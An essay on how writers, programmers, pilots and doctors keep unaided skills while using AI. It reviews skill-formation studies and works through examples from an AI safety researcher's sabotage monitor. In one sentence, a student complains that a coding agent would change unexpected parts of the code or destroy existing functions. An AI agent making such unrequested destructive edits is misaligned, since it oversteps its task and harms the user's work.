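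### Should researchers draft with AI?

One researcher argued on an internet forum that nobody should use AI for brainstorming or core writing in research. The researcher had spent a day with a group brainstorming a grant proposal on AI safety. The lead author started the day with a document of ten ideas from ChatGPT, and the group ended with almost the same document. The researcher thought the ideas were dated and that other teams had already tried them, but the project got its funding. The researcher also believes that colleagues' unaided drafts have become much worse within a year.

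This is one person's observation, and nobody knows what the group would have proposed without ChatGPT. Still, it's a clear example of a group leaving the search for a claim to ChatGPT. They could have done this themselves by writing down their own ideas before anyone saw the list.

Requarth is less certain that AI does harm, but doubts the usual compromise of handing over the needless struggle and keeping the useful kind. A paragraph may not come together because the writer is tired, because the right words won't come, or because there is a gap in the reasoning. Only the gap requires more thinking, but all three feel the same at the time. Since people often misjudge their own learning, Requarth concludes that writers can't reliably tell which struggle is useful until it's over. Experience doesn't seem to help much. After 15 years of professional writing, Requarth still accepts a serviceable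 AI paragraph and realizes much later that the thinking never happened.

That is a good reason not to rely on how the struggle feels. A writer can instead close the document and try to say her point aloud in one plain sentence. If she can, she probably just needs to find the words; if not, she should keep working on the idea. This check is untested, and a tired person might fail it even when her idea is clear.

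Requarth also gives the opposing case, that the benefit may come from putting ideas into any external form. If so, explaining them to a colleague could work as well as writing. Even a conversation with an AI might work, provided the person does the explaining. AI also helps people who write in a second language. A study in Science found that researchers who adopted language models posted between a third and a half more papers, with the largest gains among non-native English speakers, though this figure doesn't show how good the papers were.

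People disagree mainly about who should come up with the ideas and write the first draft, and much less about editing. The forum author accepts AI for editing and grammar, and Requarth used Claude for research and for feedback on the essay's finished draft. Requarth would especially protect early work, such as a scientist's first papers and grant proposals, as a cautious bet that more of the struggle matters at that stage.

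### What professional writers say they practice

In *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026) asked 403 people in writing jobs how much effort they put into developing their skills compared with before they used generative AI. For writing skills, the average answer was 4.65 on a seven-point scale, slightly above the midpoint, so the typical writer didn't report cutting back.

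People who saw AI as a rival reported putting more effort into their writing skills, about 0.24 points more for each extra point on a seven-point rivalry scale. Seeing AI as a collaborator was not linked to that effort. Together with age, sex and education, these attitudes explained only about 5% of the variation in effort.

The survey by Varanasi and colleagues can't support their claim that collaborating with AI leads to "long-term skill deterioration", because it measured effort rather than skill, and only at one point in time. People who saw AI as a collaborator also didn't report less effort on any of the four kinds of skill in the survey.

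Many of the writers said they had handed proofreading and summarizing to AI so that they could concentrate on storytelling or on developing a distinctive voice. Others said they had stopped practicing skills they had only partly developed, because AI could fill the gaps. This second group risks never fully learning those skills, known as never-skilling, and is giving up practice where it would probably help most.

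### A drafting procedure

With this procedure, the writer does the first three parts of writing herself. The procedure also sets in advance when to use AI, so she doesn't have to judge in the moment whether her struggle is useful.

1. **Write the claim and an outline without AI.** The claim should be one sentence that could turn out to be wrong. If she can't write it, she lists what she would need to know first.
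2. **Write the whole first draft without AI.** If a word or a fact is missing, she leaves a gap in brackets and carries on.
3. **Ask for criticism without rewriting.** For example: "Where does the reasoning fail, and where would a reader get lost? Don't suggest any wording." *Prober.ai* (2026) describes a writing tool that refuses to generate or rewrite text, but most assistants need the instruction.
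4. **Revise by hand.** Afterwards, she can have the assistant list spelling and grammar mistakes, and correct them herself.

No one seems to have tested the whole procedure. The study of students who generated ideas first supports the order of the steps, while the cover letter experiments suggest that leaving out AI-written examples could slow a beginner down. Someone new to a type of document should study a good example before starting, or compare one with her own draft afterwards. The procedure also takes longer than asking for a draft, so it isn't worth using for a routine email.

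### One paragraph from draft to revision

Suppose the AI safety researcher has tested her monitoring system on 200 files that contain sabotage, half of them short and half long. Her claim is that the monitor does badly on long files because of their length. Her outline has three points: the result, the reason and what to do about it. This is her unaided draft:

Our monitor missed 30% of the sabotage in long files but only 12% in short ones. It probably loses track of the earlier code by the time it reaches the end, so we should split long files into pieces before the monitor reads them.

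She asks the assistant for criticism without rewriting, and it makes four points:

- The third sentence gives a cause, but the figures only show a difference. Did the long files differ from the short ones in some other way?
- The recommendation depends on that cause.
- A reader can't tell how many files you tested.
- The paragraph could begin by explaining why monitoring matters.

She ignores the last point, because her readers are colleagues who already know it. To answer the first, she goes back to her data and sorts the files by the kind of sabotage they contain. Some of it is obvious, such as a deleted safety check, and some is subtle, such as a slightly changed threshold.

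| Sabotage missed | Short files | Long files |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 8 of 20 (40%) | 28 of 70 (40%) |
| Obvious | 4 of 80 (5%) | 2 of 30 (7%) |
| All | 12 of 100 (12%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

The long files simply contained more of the subtle kind. Once she compares like with like, length makes almost no difference. She rewrites the paragraph by hand:

> Our monitor missed 40% of subtle sabotage (36 of 90 files) but only about 5% of obvious sabotage (6 of 110). It missed more in long files than in short ones, but mainly because the long files contained more subtle sabotage. Only 20 of the short files had the subtle kind, so length may still matter somewhat. Before we split up long files, we should test the same sabotage in files of both lengths.

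The new paragraph has a different claim and recommendation. If she had asked the assistant to write up her outline, it might have repeated her mistake in smoother prose. With access to the data, it might have found the problem, and she would have had a correct paragraph without getting the practice.

Even so, the assistant did some of the thinking for her by asking the question. Next time, before she asks for criticism, she can underline every "because", "probably" and "therefore" in her draft and look for another explanation herself.

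### Keeping a timed piece

The paragraph about the monitor is some evidence that the researcher develops her ideas by writing, so she moves drafting prose up to "keep" and adds a timed writing exercise to her schedule. Once every four weeks, she draws a question at random from a set written by a colleague and spends 30 minutes writing about 300 words on it without AI. This raises her unaided practice from 6.5 to 7 hours every four weeks.

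She keeps each piece unedited. When she has six, she removes the dates, shuffles them and asks a colleague to rank them by how clear the claim is and how well the reasoning supports it. If her writing hadn't changed, the three earlier pieces would take the top three places only one time in 20, so that result would be a good reason to practice more often. A mixed ranking is much more likely, and she couldn't conclude much from one until she had more pieces to compare.

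## Practicing coding without AI

Reading code takes up more of the researcher's schedule than any other skill. It's also easier to test than reasoning or writing, because a colleague can plant errors in a program and count how many the researcher finds. Recent experiments have tested people this way, or with a quiz, just after they wrote code with AI.

### Learning a new library

Anthropic's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes the best-known of these experiments. The researchers had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program switches between jobs instead of finishing them one at a time, for example by starting a second download while it waits for the first. All 52 programmers used Python at least weekly, none had used Trio, and more than half had been programming for at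 least seven years.

Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed a line every second while other functions ran, and the second was to write a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone got written instructions and could search the web. Half of them also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without using AI.

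According to Anthropic's summary, the programmers without AI averaged 67% on a quiz and those with AI averaged 50% (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). The gap was probably closer to 15 percentage points than 17. Shen and Tamkin report a difference of 4.15 points on the 27-point quiz, which is 15 percentage points, although they give it as 17% in the text. The chart in the summary also shows about 65% for the group without AI. Each group had only 26 people, so the estimate is imprecise. A rough 95% interval for d runs from 0.2 to 1.3, or from a small loss to a very large one.

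The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). The time limit may have narrowed the gap, since four people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did. But some people spent up to 11 minutes in total interacting with the assistant.

The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging. A likely reason is that people without AI made more errors and had to fix them. The median person in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. People without AI also made more of the errors from which they could learn something about Trio, such as leaving out `await`, which can keep a function from ever running. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned to compare types of question, though, so a second experiment would need to confirm the debugging result.

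The setup favored speed over learning. The researchers paid everyone a flat $150, told them to finish as fast as they could, and encouraged the AI group to use the assistant. One person in that group wrote afterwards that they "got lazy" and hadn't read the introduction to Trio closely. People often hurry through unfamiliar work this way, but someone who uses an assistant to learn might do better.

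### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI into six patterns:

| How they used the assistant | People | Time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
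| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups include 24 of the 26 people. The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 33%. The other twelve averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers who had no AI.

As in the earlier experiments, people chose how to use the assistant, so the patterns don't show that asking for explanations protects learning, a limitation Anthropic acknowledges in its summary. For example, the seven who asked only about concepts may have been strong programmers who didn't need help with the code.

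The groups are also tiny. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points (calculated from the 4.15-point gap and the effect size), so an average of two people could easily be off by 15 percentage points. The 86% is therefore very weak evidence that generating code and then asking about it works better than the other methods. The habit still takes little extra time to try, since those two people took about as long as the programmers without AI.

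Nine people pasted the assistant's code into their file, and nine typed it out by hand. Those who typed it took longer, but their quiz scores were not noticeably different, so copying code by hand doesn't seem to be much better practice than pasting it.

### People who used AI anyway

Before the main experiment, Shen and Tamkin ran four pilots. In the first, with 39 people, 35% of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, typically by copying the instructions into an assistant and pasting back the result. In the second, with 107 people, they gave much clearer warnings, but about 25% still used AI, some of them during the quiz as well. They then moved to a platform that let them record people's screens.

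In any unsupervised experiment, participants who are told not to use AI may use it anyway. If a quarter of the "no AI" group secretly does so, the two groups become more alike and the measured effect will usually be too small. Skills tests that people take at home have the same problem.

The fourth pilot had only 20 people, but it suggests where the assistant saved time. People with AI finished much faster (d = 1.11), partly because those without it got stuck on Python syntax unrelated to Trio. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for everyone in the main experiment, and most of the speed advantage disappeared. Recalling syntax is one of the skills the researcher decided to let go, and this pilot somewhat supports her decision.

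### How far the result reaches

The quiz came right after the tasks, so nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted a month or closed after a week of using Trio at work. The experiment also covered only one library and lasted about an hour. Everyone was new to Trio, so the study tested never-skilling rather than deskilling.

GPT-4o is an old model now, but a stronger one wouldn't have left less work for the people who delegated everything, because GPT-4o could already write both solutions in full. A stronger model might explain Trio better, which would help people who asked for explanations. The change from chat to agents is probably more important. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because users don't even have to work out what to ask at each step.

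*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a field study, found that practice styles differed between cohorts but couldn't show that AI caused the difference, so it cites Shen and Tamkin's small experiment for causal evidence.

Results from a broader set of studies are milder. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser et al., 2026) combined ten studies in which 1,069 students learned programming with or without AI. Students who learned with AI scored slightly higher on exams, but the difference could be due to chance (g = 0.14, 95% interval −0.18 to 0.47; g is a version of d adjusted for small samples).

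That average mixes two kinds of exam. In studies that let the AI group keep using AI during the exam, those students did far better than the others (g = 0.76). In studies that didn't, the groups did not clearly differ (g = −0.06, 95% interval −0.36 to 0.24). Only the second result measures unaided skill, and it is consistent with anything from a moderate loss to a modest gain.

The meta-analysis covers studies up to early December 2025, so it doesn't include Shen and Tamkin's. Their result is much worse than the meta-analysis's average, but results varied so much between studies that one this bad isn't surprising. The students in the meta-analysis were also taking courses, some of which lasted more than ten weeks, while the Trio learners had an hour and a reason to hurry. But six of the ten studies weren't true experiments, so their groups may have differed from the start.

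### Finding errors in AI-assisted code

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested how well people understand code they have just produced. Each of 35 students, academics and professional developers wrote one short Java program by hand and another with a chat assistant, and read only a description of a third. The researchers then planted four errors in each person's own programs and five in a ready-made version of the third. Without advance warning, they asked participants to find the errors by reading the code.

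| Code | Errors found | Time spent | Wrongly marked as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% of marks |
| Written with AI | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% of marks |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% of marks |

The difference between handwritten and AI-assisted code is fairly small, and only just statistically significant when measured as time per error found (p = 0.043). Part of the difference comes from memory, since people said they had found 59% of the errors in their handwritten code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code.

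The assistant also saved people about ten minutes of writing per program, but they spent 30 seconds longer looking for errors and missed roughly one more error for every three programs. That is acceptable for a throwaway script, but in payment code or a safety monitor, one more missed error may matter far more than the half hour saved over three programs. These programs were also very short, and three participants said they expected a bigger difference in larger ones.

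### When an agent writes the code

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested an agent. They had 54 computer science students build a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe, and randomly gave each student one of two assistants. One was an agent that edited the student's files directly. The other was a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so students had to write or adapt most of the code themselves. Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the game's requirements. Then both groups answered questions about their own code:

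| Question | Agent | Restricted chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

The largest gap matters least in practice. Students who used the agent were barely better than chance at recognizing their own snippets, but anyone can check that by opening the file. Knowing what a piece of code is for is closer to what a reviewer needs, and the agent group was clearly worse at it. The groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change, arguably the most useful ability tested, though Balepur and colleagues suggest that those questions may have been too easy.

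The students then had 20 minutes to add features, including a reset button and a new way to win, with only the restricted chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well. Further analysis suggests that the agent users understood their code less but had better code to build on, and that these effects canceled out. This may not hold for larger projects or when the agent's code is worse.

How carefully students reviewed the agent's work may also matter. Those who at some point accepted its changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who at some point let changes through by typing the next request. These figures cover only seven and six students, respectively, and the careful reviewers already knew more about web programming. Even they scored below the chatbot group's average of about 84%.

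### What engineers at AI companies report

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half said they could fully hand over no more than 20% of their work.

Some had noticed that they were losing skills or knowledge. One engineer used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall the details in conversation, but now had to ask the AI. Another pointed out that people debugging a hard problem by hand read a lot of irrelevant code, which teaches them how the system works. Claude goes straight to the problem, so its user learns less. One person worried more about losing the ability to supervise Claude safely than about losing the ability to work alone.

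Other engineers weren't worried. One agreed that their skills were fading but said they could get them back if needed. Research on relearning gives this some support, except for skills needed to catch errors. Another engineer thought that talk of "getting rusty" wrongly assumes programming will one day go back to how it was.

Many engineers had also gained abilities. Some server specialists, for example, now build user interfaces. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports something similar from a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft. About 37% described using AI for work they couldn't do before, and developers also reported learning new skills with it.

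These are impressions, and neither survey tested anyone's unaided skill. Anthropic's staff were also describing their employer's product in a survey that wasn't anonymous. Still, some of them occasionally solve a problem by hand to stay sharp, even when they know Claude could do it, and that habit is worth copying.

### What an agent's user still has to do

Someone whose agent writes whole features has to say precisely what the program should do, tell whether a change does that, and find the cause when it doesn't. Testing the finished program covers only part of this work. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed people who code with AI and found that non-developers, novices and professionals all tended to agree that AI-generated code can look correct and still behave wrongly. A security engineer at Anthropic called one of Claude's solutions "really smart in the dangerous way", with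 a flaw that only someone with experience would have recognized.

As with the checkout page, you can tell little about a person from the working program they delivered. Balepur and colleagues quizzed students on web programming before they started. Among students who had the agent, the quiz scores didn't predict how well the first version of the game worked, but they did predict how well the students understood it.

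None of this requires perfect recall of syntax, which is partly why Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz. But that doesn't mean people can stop writing code altogether. If the programmers without AI became better at debugging because they had to fix their own mistakes, writing some code by hand is good debugging practice, even for someone who never does it at work.

### Four exercises

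Each of these exercises practices a different skill.

| Skill | Exercise | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Following code | Predict a program's output before running it | The prediction is right, including for one unusual input |
| Debugging | Find errors that someone has planted | She finds and explains every error and marks no correct line |
| Writing code | Rebuild a small module from memory | It passes the original's tests |
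| Supervising an agent | Review a change before reading the agent's summary | She can say what changed and name an input that might break it |

For the first exercise, a programmer needs only 10 to 20 lines of code from a real project. She writes down the exact output she expects, then runs the program. If she was wrong, she prints the values at each step until she finds the first line that did something she didn't expect. An empty list is a good choice for an unusual input.

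A colleague can plant the errors for the second exercise. Oertel and colleagues used errors that still let the program start, such as a number that is off by one, a reversed condition, or a plus sign in place of a minus. The colleague shouldn't say how many there are, or the person practicing will stop looking once she has found that many. If nobody is available, an assistant can plant the errors and save the answers in a separate file.

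To rebuild a module (a self-contained part of a program), a programmer studies 30 to 60 lines until she can explain them, closes the file, and writes her own version the next day. It doesn't have to match the original line by line.

Before she reviews an agent's change, she writes down which files she expects it to have touched. One student in the tic-tac-toe trial complained that the agent would "change somewhere unexpected or even destroy the original functions". She then reads the change, describes it in one sentence, and runs the input she thinks might break it. She reads the agent's summary only after these steps, and notes anything she missed and anything the summary left out.

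These exercises resemble what the experiments measured, but the experiments didn't test whether doing them regularly keeps anyone's skills intact.

### A debugging drill

This drill takes about ten minutes, so it fits into one of the researcher's code-reading sessions. A colleague gives her a short program and this description: "The monitor gives every file a score from 0 to 100 and flags any file that scores at or above the threshold. The function should return the share of sabotaged files that the monitor failed to flag."

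```python
def miss_rate(files, threshold):
    missed = 0
    for f in files:
        if f["sabotaged"] and f["score"] <= threshold:
            missed += 1
    return missed / len(files)

files = [
    {"sabotaged": True,  "score": 80},
    {"sabotaged": True,  "score": 50},
    {"sabotaged": True,  "score": 20},
    {"sabotaged": False, "score": 10},
    {"sabotaged": False, "score": 60},
]
print(miss_rate(files, 50))
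```

First she works out the right answer from the description alone. Three files contain sabotage. The monitor flags the two that score 80 and 50 and misses the one that scores 20, so the answer should be 1/3, or about 0.33.

Next she predicts what the program will actually print. It counts a sabotaged file as missed if the file scores 50 or less, which gives two missed files, and divides that by all five files. She writes down 0.4 and the program prints 0.4, so she has read the code correctly even though the code is wrong.

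The code has two errors. `<=` should be `<`, because the monitor flags a file that scores exactly 50. The last line of the function should divide by the number of sabotaged files, not the total number of files. The errors partly cancel, which is why 0.4 looks plausible. On real data, the second error could severely understate the miss rate. If 10 of 1,000 files contain sabotage and the monitor clearly misses 5 of them, the program reports a miss rate of 0.5% instead of 50%.

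She then writes a small test for each error. A single sabotaged file that scores 50 should give 0, but the program returns 1. One sabotaged file that scores 20 together with one clean file should give 1, but the program returns 0.5. She makes both repairs:

```python
def miss_rate(files, threshold):
    missed = 0
    sabotaged = 0
    for f in files:
        if f["sabotaged"]:
            sabotaged += 1
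            if f["score"] < threshold:
                missed += 1
    return missed / sabotaged
```

All three cases now give the correct result. She passes because she found both errors, explained them, and had a test that exposed each one. She could have improved her answer by pointing out that the new version crashes if no file contains sabotage, and asking the colleague what it should return in that case.

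A typical failure is to change `<=` to `<`, see the output drop from 0.4 to 0.2, and stop because something improved. The programmer can avoid this only if she worked out the correct output beforehand. Another failure is to rewrite the whole function without finding out what was wrong. The new version may work, but she has practiced writing code instead of debugging it, and at work she can't rewrite every file an agent edits.

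She can work out what to practice from the step where she went wrong. If she predicted something other than 0.4, she needs more practice following code. If she predicted 0.4 but thought it was the right answer, she misread the description and should practice working out expected results by hand. If she knew the output was wrong but couldn't find the cause, she should practice writing smaller tests that each isolate one part.

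One drill proves little, so she keeps a running count. The people in Oertel's experiment found about two thirds of the errors in unfamiliar code that they couldn't run. Since she can run her code, and her job is to catch sabotage, she might aim to find at least 16 of every 20 planted errors, with no more than two false alarms.

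## What professions, employers and schools have done

The researcher can run these drills on her own, but her team can lose a skill even if she keeps hers, because people leave or everyone assumes that somebody else is still in practice. Airlines have dealt with this problem for decades, and hospitals and schools are starting to.

### Pilots without their automation

Airline pilots let automatic systems do most of the flying but have to take over when those systems fail, the situation Bainbridge worried about. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours each. A copilot carried out their orders but gave no advice.

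The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. Only two of the 16 ever practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows how to steer) turned off, but they still held course, altitude and speed fairly well as a group. They had the most trouble with aborted landings. In one of the two hand-flying conditions, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed 12 times out of 32.

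The pilots were worse at keeping track of the flight. A computer normally tracks the plane's position and starts each new leg of the route. Without it, only one pilot got through the arrival, approach and aborted landing with no significant error. Seven misjudged where they had to break off the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Nearly all the pilots could still operate the older radio navigation equipment. Their mistakes came from failing to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

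The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly turned off the system that would have warned the pilots. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 noticed that something was wrong, but five didn't visibly check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude.

The study can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them earlier and there was no comparison group. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills by following along while the computer navigates. But some pilots may be less attentive with or without automation.

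If the same split applies to programming, someone who supervises an agent may still be able to write a loop but struggle to explain how the system's parts fit together. That would be a reason to practice tracing and diagnosis before typing code.

### Rules and advice on flying by hand

US rules already reflect that mental skills fade faster. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots may fly by sight after almost two years without flying, if they carry no passengers. To fly on instruments, which is mentally harder, they may go only six months. But these limits cover pilots who stop flying, and an airline pilot can fly every week while hardly practicing either skill.

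The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommends in *Flightpath Management* (2022) that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on normal flights, at times for the whole departure and arrival. The captain decides when, after considering things like weather, traffic and fatigue. The document advises against quotas such as 10 hours a month unless scientific evidence supports the number. The FAA still lists the document as active, but it isn't binding. Separate training rules do require pilots to perform certain maneuvers by hand, including recovering from a stall and taking off with a simulated engine failure.

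Europe's regulator, EASA, is more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), also non-binding, encourages practice in training and, "when feasible", on normal flights, but says airlines should first assess the conditions carefully. It notes that some European airlines require full automation except at takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

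Advice alone doesn't seem to be enough. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports on a survey of training managers and chief pilots at about 23 airlines. Most favored hand-flying practice on normal flights, but some of them said that many airlines discourage or even prohibit it. About 30% said they knew little about how well their pilots could fly by hand.

Pilots also have a personal reason to avoid hand-flying practice. Airlines monitor flight data for deviations, and one survey respondent described pilots who don't want to "show up as being the bad guys." EASA recommends using the same kind of monitoring to judge whether hand-flying is making flights less precise. This is sensible for safety but will discourage practice if pilots expect to be blamed for small deviations.

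### The colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. A common measure of quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared only examinations without AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, did both sets. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

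In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. There are several specific objections:

- **The patients differed.** The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the drop remained. But they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come in, so other differences are possible.
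- **Nobody recorded how long the doctors looked.** This matters because the clinics became much busier. Poland suspended its screening program, the clinics took more patients from waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors in a hurry could miss more adenomas without having lost any skill.
- **Other measures didn't clearly fall.** Margondai and colleagues consider this difficult to square with a real loss of skill.

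The last objection is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, nearly the same proportion as the detection rate, although this drop wasn't statistically significant. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't fall, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a 20% drop.

More puzzlingly, the doctors hardly stopped practicing. In the second period, they did 47% of their examinations without AI, and the number of these unaided examinations was nearly as high as before. Three months of that is very unlikely to make experienced doctors forget how to spot an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when the AI was off. If so, extra unaided sessions may not help much, since these doctors already had plenty.

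The examinations with AI raise the same doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the 28.4% from before they started using AI, though that difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have become less attentive even with the AI on, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

### Looking for the same effect elsewhere

The closest thing to a replication found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth, not necessarily an adenoma) of 5 mm or more.

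| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was that inexperienced doctors improved while they had AI. For experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) in the Polish study. The intervals overlap, so a modest loss would fit both studies.

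The two studies also tested different situations, since the Polish doctors were switching between AI and no AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. AI also didn't improve the experienced Norwegians' results, so they may never have relied on it. For the inexperienced doctors, ordinary learning could have hidden a loss because the phases were many months apart. The same problem affects a three-year Japanese study that Pedersen and colleagues cite, in which unaided detection rates didn't decline.

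The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. There is therefore much less evidence of deskilling in medicine than the publicity about that study suggests.

Doctors have proposed remedies for deskilling. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter with the same title as the study, recommends scheduled practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. The separate records are the better idea. The Polish clinics in effect already had scheduled work without AI, but performance without it still dropped, and the clinics would not have known about the drop without the records.

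### Accountants who lost their system

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a study of accountants that Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team published in 2018. The accountants had used an automated system, though not an AI one, for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Ordinary disuse is a much more plausible explanation here than in Poland, because the system had done the work for years. But this is one group of accountants, and any who joined after the system arrived may never have learned the tasks. The group also discovered the problem only after the system was gone. A trial day without it once a year would have revealed the problem sooner.

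Rinta-Kahila advises people to be aware of how much work they give to AI and to question what it produces. That is good advice, but awareness alone didn't stop the chess players from overusing their help button.

### Conferences, hiring committees and schools

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows authors to use AI but asks them to show that they understand their papers. The program committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission must now include a video of an author explaining the work. Authors can each submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names.

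The conference's public list had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. The new rules didn't keep submissions down, although there might have been even more without them.

For hiring committees, a long list of publications is now weaker evidence of ability. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), Lance Fortnow reports that a group of theory faculty wants committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. That would reward candidates for understanding a few papers well instead of producing many.

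Education Week reported in September 2026 that the two largest US school districts had announced restrictions on generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. It's too early to know how either will affect learning.

Outside aviation, it's hard to find an employer or an AI safety training program that publicly requires regular unaided work. Some Anthropic engineers sometimes solve problems by hand, but they do so by choice.

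### What each method can and can't do

| Method | What it can secure | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI | Students attempt the work themselves in class | They use AI at home, and lose helpful tutors too |
| Unaided exam | Evidence of what a person can do | People prepare for a familiar test |
| Oral explanation | Evidence that a person understands the work | They rehearse it, or couldn't have done the work themselves |
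| Required practice hours | Time for practice | People fill the hours with easy tasks |
| Rotation (taking turns to do a task unaided) | Several people who can do it | Some people swap their turns away, or pay less attention |

Bans are the hardest to enforce, since even paid participants in Shen and Tamkin's pilots used AI after being told not to. A ban would have prevented the harm from the open chatbot in the Turkish trial, but it would also have ruled out the Gemini lessons that helped students in Sierra Leone. Bans make most sense for young children learning basic skills and for exams.

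Exams give the most direct evidence of skill, as long as people can't predict them. The FAA warns that pilots know many of the standard hand-flying exercises so well that the exercises may not measure their real skill. It suggests surprise tests, such as flying a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out without a flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control. In Casner's experiment, pilots who said they had practiced dealing with puzzling instruments in their airline's training did no better than the others when the instruments failed. That comparison involves only 16 people, but it fits the FAA's concern.

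An oral explanation is easy to rehearse for a recorded video, but much harder to rehearse if someone will ask follow-up questions. "What would change if you dropped this assumption?" is a good one because the answer usually isn't in the paper. Even so, someone who understands a proof perfectly may have no chance of finding one themselves. This may not matter to conference organizers, but it should matter to an employer who needs people to work without AI.

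Required practice hours are the easiest to record but probably the least informative, because one person may stay competent on an hour a month while another needs four. An employer who needs a skill should require people to pass an occasional unaided test, give them paid time to practice, and let them decide how much they need.

### Why nobody volunteers

Practicing without AI takes one person's time now, but the whole team shares the benefit later. Suppose a member of a five-person team spends 24 hours a year practicing, and this saves the team 60 hours of delays, or 12 hours for each member. The team gains 36 hours overall, but she loses 12, so if all the members consider only their own hours, nobody practices.

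An employee looks slower than her colleagues while she practices, which is a bigger problem if her manager compares people's output each month. Pilots who fly by hand similarly risk showing up in the flight data. According to one comment in Halldale's survey, less experienced pilots practice less than experienced ones, although they presumably need it more. Employers also risk paying someone to stay in practice who then leaves for a competitor.

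Krakauer extends his model to whole populations and finds that a society can get stuck with nearly everyone dependent on a tool, even if broad competence would be better for all. As in the five-person example, people acting sensibly on their own can produce a result that none of them wants. The model doesn't show that this is actually happening.

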